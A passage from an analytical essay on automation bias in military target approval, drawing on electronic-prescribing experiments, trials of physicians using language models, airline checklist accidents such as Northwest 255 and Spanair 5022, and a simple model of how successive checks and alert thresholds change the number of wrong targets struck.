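| Wrong targets that get through | 30 | about 30 | about 41 |

The software improves detection of one kind of error, but the approver relaxes about the whole file. Approvers could avoid the loss by relaxing only about the errors that the software detects, but the experiments give little reason to expect that they will. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail to announce an event and that the gauges never failed, yet they still relied on the aid's silence instead of checking the gauges. Knowing about a weakness helps even less when errors are rare. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), strong warnings about the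 downsides of relying on the software reduced misses when cancers were common, but not when they were rare.

### Distrust of good advice

People also reject automated advice that would have helped them. When Kunar let participants choose whether to call up the software's markings, few did. The drone studies show that false alarms also make people slower to act on warnings that may be right. Such distrust can be dangerous. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the United States Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

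People tend to distrust software when its mistakes are visible, as false alarms are, or when using it takes an extra step. They tend to trust it too much when it runs by default, its failures are silent, and other work is waiting. A pass on an approval screen usually meets all three conditions, whereas a flag on the same screen is visible, often wrong, and creates work for whoever has to resolve it.

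The same approver can over-trust a check's passes and under-trust its flags. The two tendencies do not balance out, because dismissing a correct flag and accepting a false pass both lead to the approval of a wrong target. Distrusting a pass takes time and sometimes means losing the chance to strike a sound target. The delay is itself harmful in an urgent operation, but an approver who wrongly distrusts a pass can correct the mistake by opening the file.

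## Medical software: silent screens and too many alerts

When a doctor enters a medicine, electronic prescribing software compares it with the patient's conditions, allergies and other medicines. If the software finds a problem, it shows an alert. Otherwise the prescription goes ahead, so the absence of an alert works much like a clearance. Researchers have studied what doctors do when the software misses a dangerous prescription, and when it warns about so many harmless ones that they stop reading the warnings. A common remedy for too many alerts is to show fewer, which can cause the software to miss more dangerous prescriptions.

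### An error with no alert

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case gave a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe everything on the list except medicines they believed to be errors. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

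In three of each student's nine cases, the software worked properly and warned only about the dangerous medicine. In three others it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. In the last three it was off, and the students knew this. The researchers also varied the workload within each set of three, so that one case listed three medicines, one listed three and interrupted the student with a dose calculation, and one listed eight.

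The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and it contained what they needed to recognise the errors. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they should always double-check with the reference and believe it if the two disagreed. The researchers did not tell them which kinds of error the software looked for.

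The share of students who missed the dangerous medicine was as follows.

| Case | Software off | Correct software | Wrong software | Increase with wrong software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 33.3 points |
| Three medicines and an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5 points |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 26.7 points |

The paper prints the increases with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. The first is a relative rise of about 73 percent. Students also obeyed the false alerts, leaving out the safe medicine 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 percentage points more often than with the software off.

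Across all three kinds of case, students working without the software caught 51 percent of the dangerous prescriptions. When the software was on and failed to flag the error, they caught 22 percent, even though they had just been told to always double-check.

Whether the software makes the whole process worse depends on how often it fails. Students missed only 8.3 percent of the errors with correct software, and 49 percent without software. If the software failed in one case in ten, and students behaved as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 15 percent in total. On the same assumption about their behavior, the software would have to fail in roughly 59 percent of cases before students missed more errors with it than without it. Even if they caught nothing that the software missed, a failure rate of one in ten would bring the total to only about 17 percent.

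Prescribing software that covers most errors is therefore well worth having, but a check with a large blind spot may not be. The invented check described earlier could not detect outdated records and caught 40 percent of all wrong targets. If people using it caught errors at the same rates as the students, they would miss slightly more than people with no check at all. The students' figures do not transfer to approvers, but the comparison shows how a check with a tested catch rate of 80 percent could add nothing.

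Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false warning about another one, so the experiment does not measure the effect of silence alone. A student who dealt with the false warning may have thought the problem was solved, whereas an approver looking at a cleared target with no flags does not have that distraction. On the other hand, a student who realized the warning was false had a reason to distrust the software for the rest of the case, and an approver who sees no flags does not have that reason.

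Lyell and colleagues expected interruptions and longer lists to make students rely on the software more, but neither made a reliable difference. They suspect that the harder cases were not hard enough, since students already missed nearly half the errors in the easy ones. Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people monitored an automated system efficiently when they had nothing else to do. Lyell's students had one task and no time limit, and they still relied on the software. An approver with a single file and a free hour may therefore be at more risk than the flight experiments suggested.

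### What the students looked up

The software in the prescribing experiment also logged what people looked up, which Skitka's flight experiments did not record. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log to measure how often the students opened the drug reference and how long they spent in it, excluding the interrupted cases.

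Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference. Those who did spent 34 percent of their time in it when the software was off, 26.6 percent when it was wrong and 18.2 percent when it was correct. They were also less likely to open the entry for the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when the software was off. This is direct evidence that people seek less information when an automated check is running.

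Students who made errors had spent less of their time checking the reference. Those who missed the dangerous medicine had spent 24.7 percent of their time in it, compared with 28.4 percent for those who caught it. When the software was wrong, students who obeyed the false alert had spent 23.6 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for those who did not. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that the reduced checking caused errors. The researchers decided when the software was on, so the software must have caused the drop in reading. But they did not decide which students read more, so the evidence that less reading caused the errors is weaker. A careful student may both read more and make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

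Students often missed the error even after opening the entry that would have revealed it. This happened to 35 percent of students with the software off and 46 percent when it was wrong. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed errors also put in less mental effort. So the software seems to have reduced both how much students looked up and how well they took it in. Likewise, a log showing that an approver opened the photograph of the clinic would not prove that the approver noticed the ambulances.

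### How much correct alerts help

*Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of showing an alert. A modal alert blocks the screen until the doctor responds, and a non-modal one appears without interrupting. Twenty-four junior doctors each did 30 simulated prescribing tasks, some with each kind of alert and some with none. The odds of a prescribing error were 11.6 times lower with the modal alert than with no alert, and 3.2 times lower with the non-modal one. With so few doctors, the estimates are imprecise (the 11.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22), but both benefits are clear.

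A larger trial measured deaths. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, researchers randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to ordinary care or to care in which software read their electrocardiograms and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 4.3 percent of the patients in ordinary care died, compared with 3.6 percent of those in the software group. The reduction came mainly from patients the software classed as high-risk. Because the trial counted deaths among all patients, the result includes any deaths that occurred because physicians paid less attention when no warning came.

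Practising doctors also benefit overall from advice that is often wrong. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, had 26 British general practitioners each prescribe for 20 invented patients, a total of 520 cases. The doctors answered first, then saw the software's advice and could change their answers. The advice was right 70 percent of the time. It led doctors to correct a wrong answer in 13.1 percent of cases and to abandon a right one in 5.2 percent, raising their overall accuracy from 50.4 to 58.3 percent.

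These doctors had committed to a right answer before they gave it up, so they can't have gone wrong just because the software saved them the trouble of looking. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the mammogram experiments that people discount their own findings when software disagrees. Some of that discounting was reasonable, though. The doctors were right about half the time and the advice was right 70 percent of the time, so a doctor who copied it in every case would have done better than the group did. Given the software's reliability, the doctors as a group trusted it too little, even though they dropped a correct answer in about 27 cases. Few doctors responded to the invitation, which weakens the experiment and forced Goddard to abandon a planned test of time pressure.

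### How too many alerts weaken a silence

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing many that proved false or unimportant. The students in the prescribing experiment had not developed it. Only seven of them had any training in electronic prescribing, each case with decision support contained a single planned alert, and they followed most of the false alerts. Working clinicians see far more alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note that clinicians frequently override them, citing van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) and Nanji and colleagues (2014).

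A high override rate can occur without fatigue. In the earlier invented example, 49 of the check's 65 flags were false, so an approver with perfect judgement would override 75 percent. Fatigue begins when people stop judging each flag and dismiss them out of habit. A better sign of fatigue is that people respond less to the same alert over time. Embi and Leonard (2012) found this in a randomised study of an alert that encouraged clinicians to enrol patients in a clinical trial. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2016), a summary from a United States government patient-safety site, reports that response rates declined consistently as clinicians saw the alert more often. Ignoring an invitation to a trial is less dangerous than ignoring a drug warning, so responses to serious warnings might fall more slowly.

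Once staff override most alerts, the people who run the system have good reason to remove some. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019) studied one such change in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. Doctors no longer saw warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity. Such a change is meant to make doctors take the remaining alerts seriously, but the software then shows no warning for some combinations it used to flag.

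The invented targeting check, which flagged 16 of 20 wrong targets and 49 of 980 sound ones, illustrates the effect. Suppose staff complain about the false flags and the operators set a stricter threshold, so that the software flags only 10 of the wrong targets and 10 of the sound ones.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 65 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 25% | 50% |
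| Wrong targets among those that pass | 4 of 935 | 10 of 980 |
| Share of passed targets that are wrong | about 0.4% | about 1.0% |

The flags are now right twice as often, so staff have reason to think better of the software. But a passed target is more than twice as likely to be wrong as before. An approver who judges the software by its flags will therefore start trusting its passes more, even though they have become less reliable. The approval screen doesn't show that the threshold has changed.

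The stricter threshold may still be the right choice for the process as a whole. Suppose that tired staff used to dismiss half of the 16 correct flags. Then 12 wrong targets went forward, 8 flagged and 4 unflagged. If staff now heed 9 of the 10 correct flags, 11 wrong targets go forward, 1 flagged and 10 unflagged. The total is slightly lower, but the approver now sees a clean screen for 10 of the 11, whereas 8 of the 12 used to arrive with a dismissed flag that the approver could have questioned.

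Users can also silence a check. Clinicians interviewed for *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care* said reminders that blocked the screen could be the most irritating. Some worried that colleagues entered incorrect information when a reminder forced them to enter something, or changed their behaviour to avoid triggering it. More cautious or less experienced clinicians valued the same reminders. Scott and colleagues' blocking alert, which worked best in a short experiment, may therefore lose some of its advantage after months of daily use, and the records may become less accurate.

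The same thing could happen in a targeting unit without anyone intending to deceive. If a wide search around each target keeps flagging the same irrelevant buildings, staff may narrow it until the flags stop. Later approvers would see a clearance that staff had, in effect, produced by narrowing the search.

### Wrong advice from language models

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests with language models, which can sound confident when they are wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who used ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to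 consult the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it would be about 28 points on each. The altered group's first choice of diagnosis was also correct less often, in 76.1 percent of cases compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the average.

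The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among doctors trained to be critical. It had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. The prescribing experiment is better evidence on that question because it included a condition with the software off. The trial also tested mistaken recommendations, which are most like targeting software that proposes the wrong building. A false pass is different because it gives the approver no stated claim to dispute.

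Doctors can evidently ignore good advice from a model as well as accept bad advice, so correct advice doesn't reliably help them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an earlier trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that in another study GPT-4 did well on its own, but giving doctors access to it produced no significant improvement.

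Showing a model's reasoning may not help people notice its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased answers sharply reduced the gains, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore them. Similarly, if an automated check wrongly clears a target, an explanation from the same system might not help the person approving it notice the mistake.

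The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in cardiology, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists judged that 6.5 percent of a medical language model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They usually noticed the fabrications, and the doctors and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5 percent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they overlooked. Still, the trial suggests that subject experts can catch a model's mistakes when those mistakes are in the text in front of them.

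Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help doctors decide when to be suspicious of a model's recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the model's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

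This result is promising for target approval because the traffic light directed doctors' attention to the cases that needed it. But the traffic light is itself an automated check, and a green light beside a wrong recommendation would be another false pass. An average over six cases does not show how doctors behave when the light is wrong. Using models from three different families lowers the chance that they all make the same mistake, but it can't remove mistakes that come from the case description given to all of them.

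### From prescriptions to targets

When software was checking for errors, the students in the prescribing experiment looked up less information and caught fewer of the errors the software missed, even though they had a single task, no time limit and an explicit warning. This is the finding that carries over best to target approval, because nothing in the mechanism seems to depend on medicine. The size of the effect may not carry over.

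One reason for doubt is that many participants were students or junior doctors. Experience seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with residents, found a much stronger protective effect of training but says this needs confirmation in larger groups. In Goddard's study, less experienced doctors changed their answers more often but did not give up correct answers at a higher rate.

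Rank is a poor measure of the relevant experience. A very experienced radiologist has read thousands of mammograms, and that is the task the software assists. A general who approves targets may have decades of service but little practice in interpreting satellite images. When judging whether the building is a clinic, the general may be closer in experience to the medical students than to the radiologists.

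The students also had an advantage that approvers lack, because they could click through to a reference that was independent of the software and almost certainly right. An approver who opens the target folder may find a description taken from the same database that the check searched. Extra reading would then reinforce the mistake. Checking was easy and worthwhile in the prescribing experiment, yet more than three-quarters of the students still missed the error when the software failed to flag it.

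Errors were also common in the experiment. Every case contained one, and the software was wrong in half of the cases where it was on, so students had repeated chances to learn not to trust it. Approvers may go through hundreds of correct files between wrong ones, and the experiments on rare errors suggest that they would miss a larger share of the errors.

Hospitals also get feedback that a military may not. A doctor who prescribes the wrong medicine may hear about it from a pharmacist or see the patient react, and a hospital can count how often its staff override each alert and review the cases. This feedback is incomplete, but it lets hospitals discover that a threshold is too strict or a rule has stopped working. After a mistaken strike, the people best placed to report the error may be dead or on the other side of a front line, and a force that does not investigate may record the strike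 as a success.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. The prescribing experiment imposed no time limit, its interruptions had no measurable effect, and Goddard's test of time pressure never took place. Time pressure still seems likely to make reliance worse, and fast-moving targets leave much less time than the cases in these studies. The medical studies support the narrower point that giving approvers more time would not by itself make them use it to check.

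Unlike a hospital, a military force faces an enemy who can study its checks. Two drugs interact regardless of the alert threshold a hospital sets, so last year's miss rate is a fair guide to this year's. But an enemy who learns that a force has stopped flagging a certain kind of site can move there. The enemy can also cause alert fatigue. If fighters often use schools and clinics, lawyers will decide that many correctly flagged sites have lost their protection. Staff may then come to treat a school flag as paperwork to complete before the strike, and dismiss the flag on a school that no fighters are using.

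## Aviation: completed checklists and warnings that never sounded

Before take-off, airline pilots set the aircraft's controls and then confirm the most important settings aloud from a checklist. If they still try to take off with one of those controls set wrongly, an automatic warning should sound. The finished checklist resembles a completed target file, and the absence of a warning resembles a screen with no flags. The checklist and the warning both failed on a flight in Detroit in 1987 and on another in Madrid in 2008.

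### How a checklist becomes a recitation

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes the three steps that most airline checklists follow. One pilot reads an item aloud (the challenge), either pilot checks or sets the control, and that pilot states the result (the response). For the landing gear, the response is "down, three green", referring to the three green lights that show the wheels are locked in place. American regulations require a procedure that does not rely on pilots' memory. Reading aloud also lets each pilot supervise the other.

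In practice, pilots often answer checklist items from memory. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, explain that crews usually set the controls in a fixed order without the list, then read a shorter list of the critical items. A pilot who set a switch a minute ago may answer from the memory of setting it, and written procedures are often vague about whether the pilot must look again. The pilot may even be remembering an earlier flight, having set the same switch many times before.

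A pilot can also look at a control and see the setting they expect. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over six switches and two selectors, finds them good, and answers "Set" to the checklist item "Pressurization?" after looking at just one selector. Something similar may have happened on a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005. Maintenance staff had apparently left the pressurisation control on manual, and the pilots missed it while preparing the cockpit and again on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

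Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. He recorded 899 deviations from procedure, including trivial ones, or about 15 a flight. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or reported a wrong setting as correct. The pilots or others, such as air traffic controllers, caught 18 percent of all deviations, but the share varied greatly by type.

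| Deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot failed to call for a checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Pilot skipped the first setting of the controls and worked only from the list | 48 | 1 |
| Other checklist deviations, including answers given without looking | 133 | 17 |
| Pilot omitted a required cross-check | 113 | 1 |
| Pilot set an aircraft system wrongly | 62 | 32 |

A pilot can easily notice that a colleague has forgotten to start a checklist, because nobody is reading it aloud. If the colleague starts the list but answers without looking, the cockpit sounds normal. Similarly, an approver would probably notice that a target file had no legal review, but would struggle to tell if the reviewer had signed off without reading the file.

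These counts have limits, because Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads and could not tell whether a colleague had missed a deviation or noticed it and kept quiet. An earlier survey of airline flights, which probably recorded fewer trivial lapses, found that crews caught 36 percent of errors. Rank also seems to matter, since captains caught 27.9 percent of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1 percent of those that captains made. Staff officers watching a general may be similarly reluctant to speak up.

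### Waiting for the chime

On the same flights, pilots often relied on an alarm instead of checking the altitude themselves. As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, one pilot must call out that 1,000 feet remain, and an alarm chimes at about that point. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots failed to make this call on time in about a third of cases, often speaking only after the alarm had prompted them.

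Wiener had described this habit more than 20 years earlier, in testimony on the Detroit accident. He called it "primary backup inversion", meaning that pilots wait for the alarm and then react, when the alarm should only back up their own vigilance. This is reliance in the sense used earlier, and it usually does no harm because the autopilot levels the aircraft anyway. But if the pilots have set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who waits for it will not make the call.

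### What checklists still achieve

Despite these lapses, pilots carry out most checklist items correctly. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots erred in probably well under 1 percent of the opportunities. The checklists also caught mistakes, as when a captain forgot to tune his navigation radio for the landing and noticed because of an item on the approach checklist.

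A NASA psychologist who testified on the Detroit accident said that crews in a flight simulator tended to perform better when they read out every challenge and response as the procedure required. This is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned crews to different methods, because disciplined crews may make fewer errors for other reasons. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in 5 of 27 major American airline accidents attributed mainly to crew error, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch it. Accident figures don't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many other crews forgot such a task and found the mistake when they read the list.

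### Northwest 255: a checklist nobody read

On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These surfaces extend from the rear and front edges of the wing to give it enough lift at low speed. The aircraft barely climbed, struck a light pole and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988).

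The flight data recorder showed that nobody moved the flap lever after the aircraft left the gate. The first officer would normally have extended the flaps as the aircraft left the parking area, but at that point he had to copy a recorded airport bulletin. Then, because the runway had changed to a shorter one, he had to check whether the aircraft was light enough to use it. Meanwhile, the captain missed a turn. Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, but the captain never called for the checklist and the first officer never asked about it. The NTSB believed that both men thought they had completed the checklist because they had passed the point where crews always finished it.

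Until December 1986, the before-take-off checklist included a second flap check. The airline had put the check on both lists during a change of procedure, then removed it from the later one.

Even the before-start checklist, the one this crew completed almost as prescribed, shows signs of recitation. The first officer read the last three items in a row, answered "They're all on" for the captain, and announced that the list was complete. The captain said "On, on, on" three seconds later.

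The crew got one more clue on the runway. The automatic throttle would not engage because they had not selected the take-off mode, another step on the taxi checklist. They corrected this within about 20 seconds and carried on.

Two pilots in other Northwest aircraft later said they had seen the flaps extended. The NTSB rejected their accounts because the recorder and the wreckage both showed the flaps retracted. The dusk light may explain the mistake, but the pilots may also have remembered what a departing aircraft normally looks like.

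### What the Detroit investigators learned about the warning

The take-off warning had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the power loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat by process of elimination, but could not determine the cause. Someone may have opened the breaker, it may have tripped unnoticed, or it may have looked closed without carrying current. The first officer had spent no more than two seconds checking the breakers before the flight.

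The warning unit's failure light responded only to faults inside the unit, not to a loss of power. A warning system without power therefore looked and sounded the same as a working one that had detected no problem. An approval screen that shows no warnings is ambiguous in the same way, because the checks may have found no problem or may not have run.

A pilot riding in the cockpit heard the warning sound earlier that day, after landing at Saginaw, the stop before Detroit. According to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, Northwest required crews to test the warning when they first received an aircraft. This crew presumably tested it in Minneapolis, though the cockpit recording no longer covered that departure. They did not have to test it again in Detroit, and a test in Minneapolis could not detect a failure that happened after Saginaw.

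Douglas, which built the aircraft and had an obvious interest in blaming the pilots, later suggested that they had disabled the warning system deliberately. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported the company's claim that the same pilots may have disconnected a similar alarm on another aircraft two days before the crash. The NTSB had already considered whether the crew disabled the system to stop a nuisance warning, which would be an extreme result of alert fatigue. It could not rule this out, but found no evidence that anyone had opened the breaker during the stops at Saginaw and Detroit.

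### Whether the Detroit crew trusted the warning

The NTSB found "no indication" that the pilots had failed to set the flaps because they expected the warning to catch the omission. It considered the question because other Northwest pilots had said that some crews briefly advanced the throttles while taxiing and, if no warning sounded, assumed that the aircraft was ready for take-off. One of the airline's check pilots recommended the practice to crews.

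The practice could expose a slightly wrong trim setting before the aircraft reached the runway, but silence did not show that the warning worked, since a system without power would also be silent. The NTSB pointed out that pilots could test the warning only by running its functional test or by advancing the throttles with a setting they knew to be wrong. An approver has the same problem, because a run of clean results does not show that the software can detect a protected site.

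The case for misplaced trust is stronger for the period after the take-off began. The NTSB concluded that the silence would have reinforced the pilots' belief that the flaps were set. When stall warnings began at lift-off, they probably thought they had met windshear, a sudden change in the wind that other crews had reported that evening. The drill for windshear does not involve moving the flaps, and the aircraft was flyable for only 14 seconds. On this account, the silence helped to hide the omission but did not cause it. Neither pilot survived, so what they believed remains an inference.

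### Spanair 5022: the right answer for the wrong setting

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82, the same basic type of aircraft, crashed on take-off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, published its final report in 2011.

The crew had already taxied out once and returned because an air temperature probe was reading too high. According to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the report, they set off again after an hour's delay, skipped critical checklist items and left the flaps and slats retracted.

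The Madrid crew, unlike the one in Detroit, answered aloud about the flaps. According to the Wikipedia article *Spanair Flight 5022*, they skipped the flap item on the after-start checklist. Then, on the last checklist before take-off, the copilot recited the correct flap and slat values without checking them. Investigators concluded in their provisional report, quoted in La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people*, that the crew had not really verified the cockpit indications during these final items. The copilot's response would have sounded correct to anyone listening, and a file with a plausible entry in every required field can mislead an approver in the same way.

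The take-off warning also failed to sound in Madrid, and according to Aviation Safety Network, the Spanish investigators could not reliably establish why. One possible explanation is a relay fault. *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, an accident summary, explains that a single relay signalled to both the take-off warning and the temperature probe's heater whether the aircraft was on the ground. The warning should work only on the ground and the heater only in the air, so a relay fault could disable the warning and overheat the probe at the same time. Airlines elsewhere had reported many earlier cases of the two failures occurring together.

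If the relay did fail in Madrid, the high temperature reading was a visible sign that the warning had stopped working. A repair that dealt only with the reading would have removed that sign without restoring the warning.

Spanair's manual required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day, so this crew very likely did not test it during the stop in Madrid. The airline changed the rule to a test before every flight two months after the crash. According to AOPA, American regulators had required such a test after the Detroit crash 21 years earlier.

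None of this establishes how much the Spanair pilots trusted the warning. Aviation Safety Network lists the missing warning and poor crew coordination as the contributing factors. The coordination was too poor to prevent departures from procedure when interruptions occurred. No alarm prompted the crew to stop, but no finding shows that they checked less carefully because they expected one. Spain's professional association of pilots, COPAC, argued in its *Revisión Independiente* (2012) that the official report did not meet the aim of an accident investigation and that parts of it led readers to misinterpret its conclusions. COPAC represents pilots, so it had a stake in how blame was assigned.

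### Korean Air 801: an alarm that could not sound

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A ground-based system should have alerted the air traffic controller that the aircraft was dangerously low, so that the controller could warn the crew. But the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted the system to stop nuisance alarms, so it no longer gave alerts in most of the airspace around the airport, including the final approach.

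In its 2000 report, the National Transportation Safety Board named this restriction as a contributing factor, but it mainly blamed the captain for briefing and executing the approach poorly and the other two crew members for failing to cross-check him. The finding does not depend on anyone having trusted the alarm.

In Detroit and Madrid, the take-off warning normally worked, so its silence was some evidence that the aircraft was ready, though that evidence proved misleading. In Guam, the alarm would have stayed silent at any altitude along the final approach, so by Bayes' rule its silence left the probability of danger unchanged. A no-strike search is equally uninformative about a district that staff have excluded from it, but an approver who does not know about the exclusion may still treat the clean result as a reason to stop looking.

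### How far the parallel with targeting goes

Pilots and approvers both receive a finished record of earlier steps, and most of those records are right. In a sample of 31 of Berman's flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible consequence. Dismukes and Berman write that pilots' checking can slowly deteriorate without their realising it, because an item they fail to check is almost always set correctly. An approver who signs without opening the photographs will also usually be right, and so will have no reason to start opening them.

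Pilots can check their aircraft's settings more easily than approvers can check a target. The Detroit pilots had a flap indicator in front of them, although once the take-off began it was outside the area they normally watched. An approver can't look directly at the building and may have only photographs and reports, some of them out of date. If pilots can neglect to glance at an indicator, approvers could more easily neglect a check that takes an hour.

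Pilots also share the danger with their passengers. The crews in Detroit and Madrid failed to set the flaps even though their own lives depended on it, so personal risk does not prevent this kind of error. An approver far from the strike lacks that incentive, which may make over-trust worse, but these accidents provide no measure of that effect.

Civil aviation also investigates its failures in public. After the Detroit crash, the NTSB held a four-day public hearing, published the cockpit transcript, and recommended changing the aircraft so that the failure light would come on when the warning system lost power. Investigators could do this because the wreckage and recorders survived and no one disputed that an accident had happened. A military force may classify the evidence from a mistaken strike, or never learn that the strike was a mistake, and targets can then keep passing a check that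 has stopped working.

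## Whether more layers of checking weaken the last one

A wrong target may have to get past several programs and several officers before it reaches the approver, much as a wrong setting on an airliner has to get past a checklist, a second pilot and an alarm before takeoff. Each added layer stops some errors, but it can also make the people after it less careful. The added layer makes the process safer only if it stops more errors than those people miss by being less careful.

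### A model of successive checks

Let c be the software's catch rate and k the approver's catch rate on the targets that the software passes. A share 1 − c of the wrong targets reaches the approver, who misses a share 1 − k of those. If the force strikes everything the approver signs, the share of wrong targets struck is

(1 − c)(1 − k)

An approver who works without software and has a catch rate of h lets through a share 1 − h. The software therefore improves the process if (1 − c)(1 − k) is smaller than 1 − h.

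Suppose an approver working alone stops 60 percent of the 20 wrong targets in the earlier list of 1,000 nominations. The fractions in the table are averages over many such lists.

| | Software's catch rate (c) | Approver's catch rate | Wrong targets reaching the approver | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | none | 0.6 (h) | 20 | 8 |
| Good software | 0.8 | 0.1 (k) | 4 | 3.6 |
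| Poor software | 0.4 | 0.1 (k) | 12 | 10.8 |

The approver stops only one wrong target in ten with either kind of software. But the good software more than halves the number of wrong targets struck, while the poor software raises it by about a third.

If the approver's catch rate falls to 0.1, the software has to stop about 56 percent of wrong targets to break even. If the approver signs everything unread, k is zero and the software has to stop 60 percent, the same share the approver used to stop alone. So for a given list, software that catches more than the approver did alone can't make the process worse, however careless the approver becomes. If the software catches less than that, the approver still has to stop some of the wrong targets that get through it. At c = 0.4, they must stop a third of the wrong targets they receive to keep the total at 8.

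The same reasoning applies to each further program. Suppose good software leaves 4 wrong targets and the approver stops 30 percent of them, so 2.8 get through. The force then adds a second program that reads the same database and stops only 10 percent of the 4, leaving 3.6. If the extra green mark lowers the approver's catch rate to 20 percent, 2.88 get through, slightly more than before. A second program with its own data source might stop half of the 4, so that only 1.6 would get through even at the lower catch rate. Layers that catch almost nothing new are therefore the most likely to do harm, because the approver may relax as much for a weak check as for a strong one.

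This model gives equal weight to all wrong targets. If the software catches mistyped coordinates in open country but approves schools wrongly listed as targets, the 3.6 errors that remain could kill more civilians than the 8 that an approver working alone would have let through.

### When speed cancels the gain

The comparison also assumes that the number of nominations stays the same. If the good software lets staff nominate ten times as many targets, and 2 percent are still wrong, the software stops 160 of the 200 wrong targets and the approver stops 4 of the remaining 40. The force then strikes 36 wrong targets, compared with 8 when the approver worked alone on the shorter list. If the list grows more than about 2.2 times, the force strikes more wrong targets than it did without the software.

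The share of nominations that end in a mistaken strike has still fallen, from 0.8 to 0.36 percent, so a force could truthfully report that its process had become more accurate while hitting more than four times as many wrong targets.

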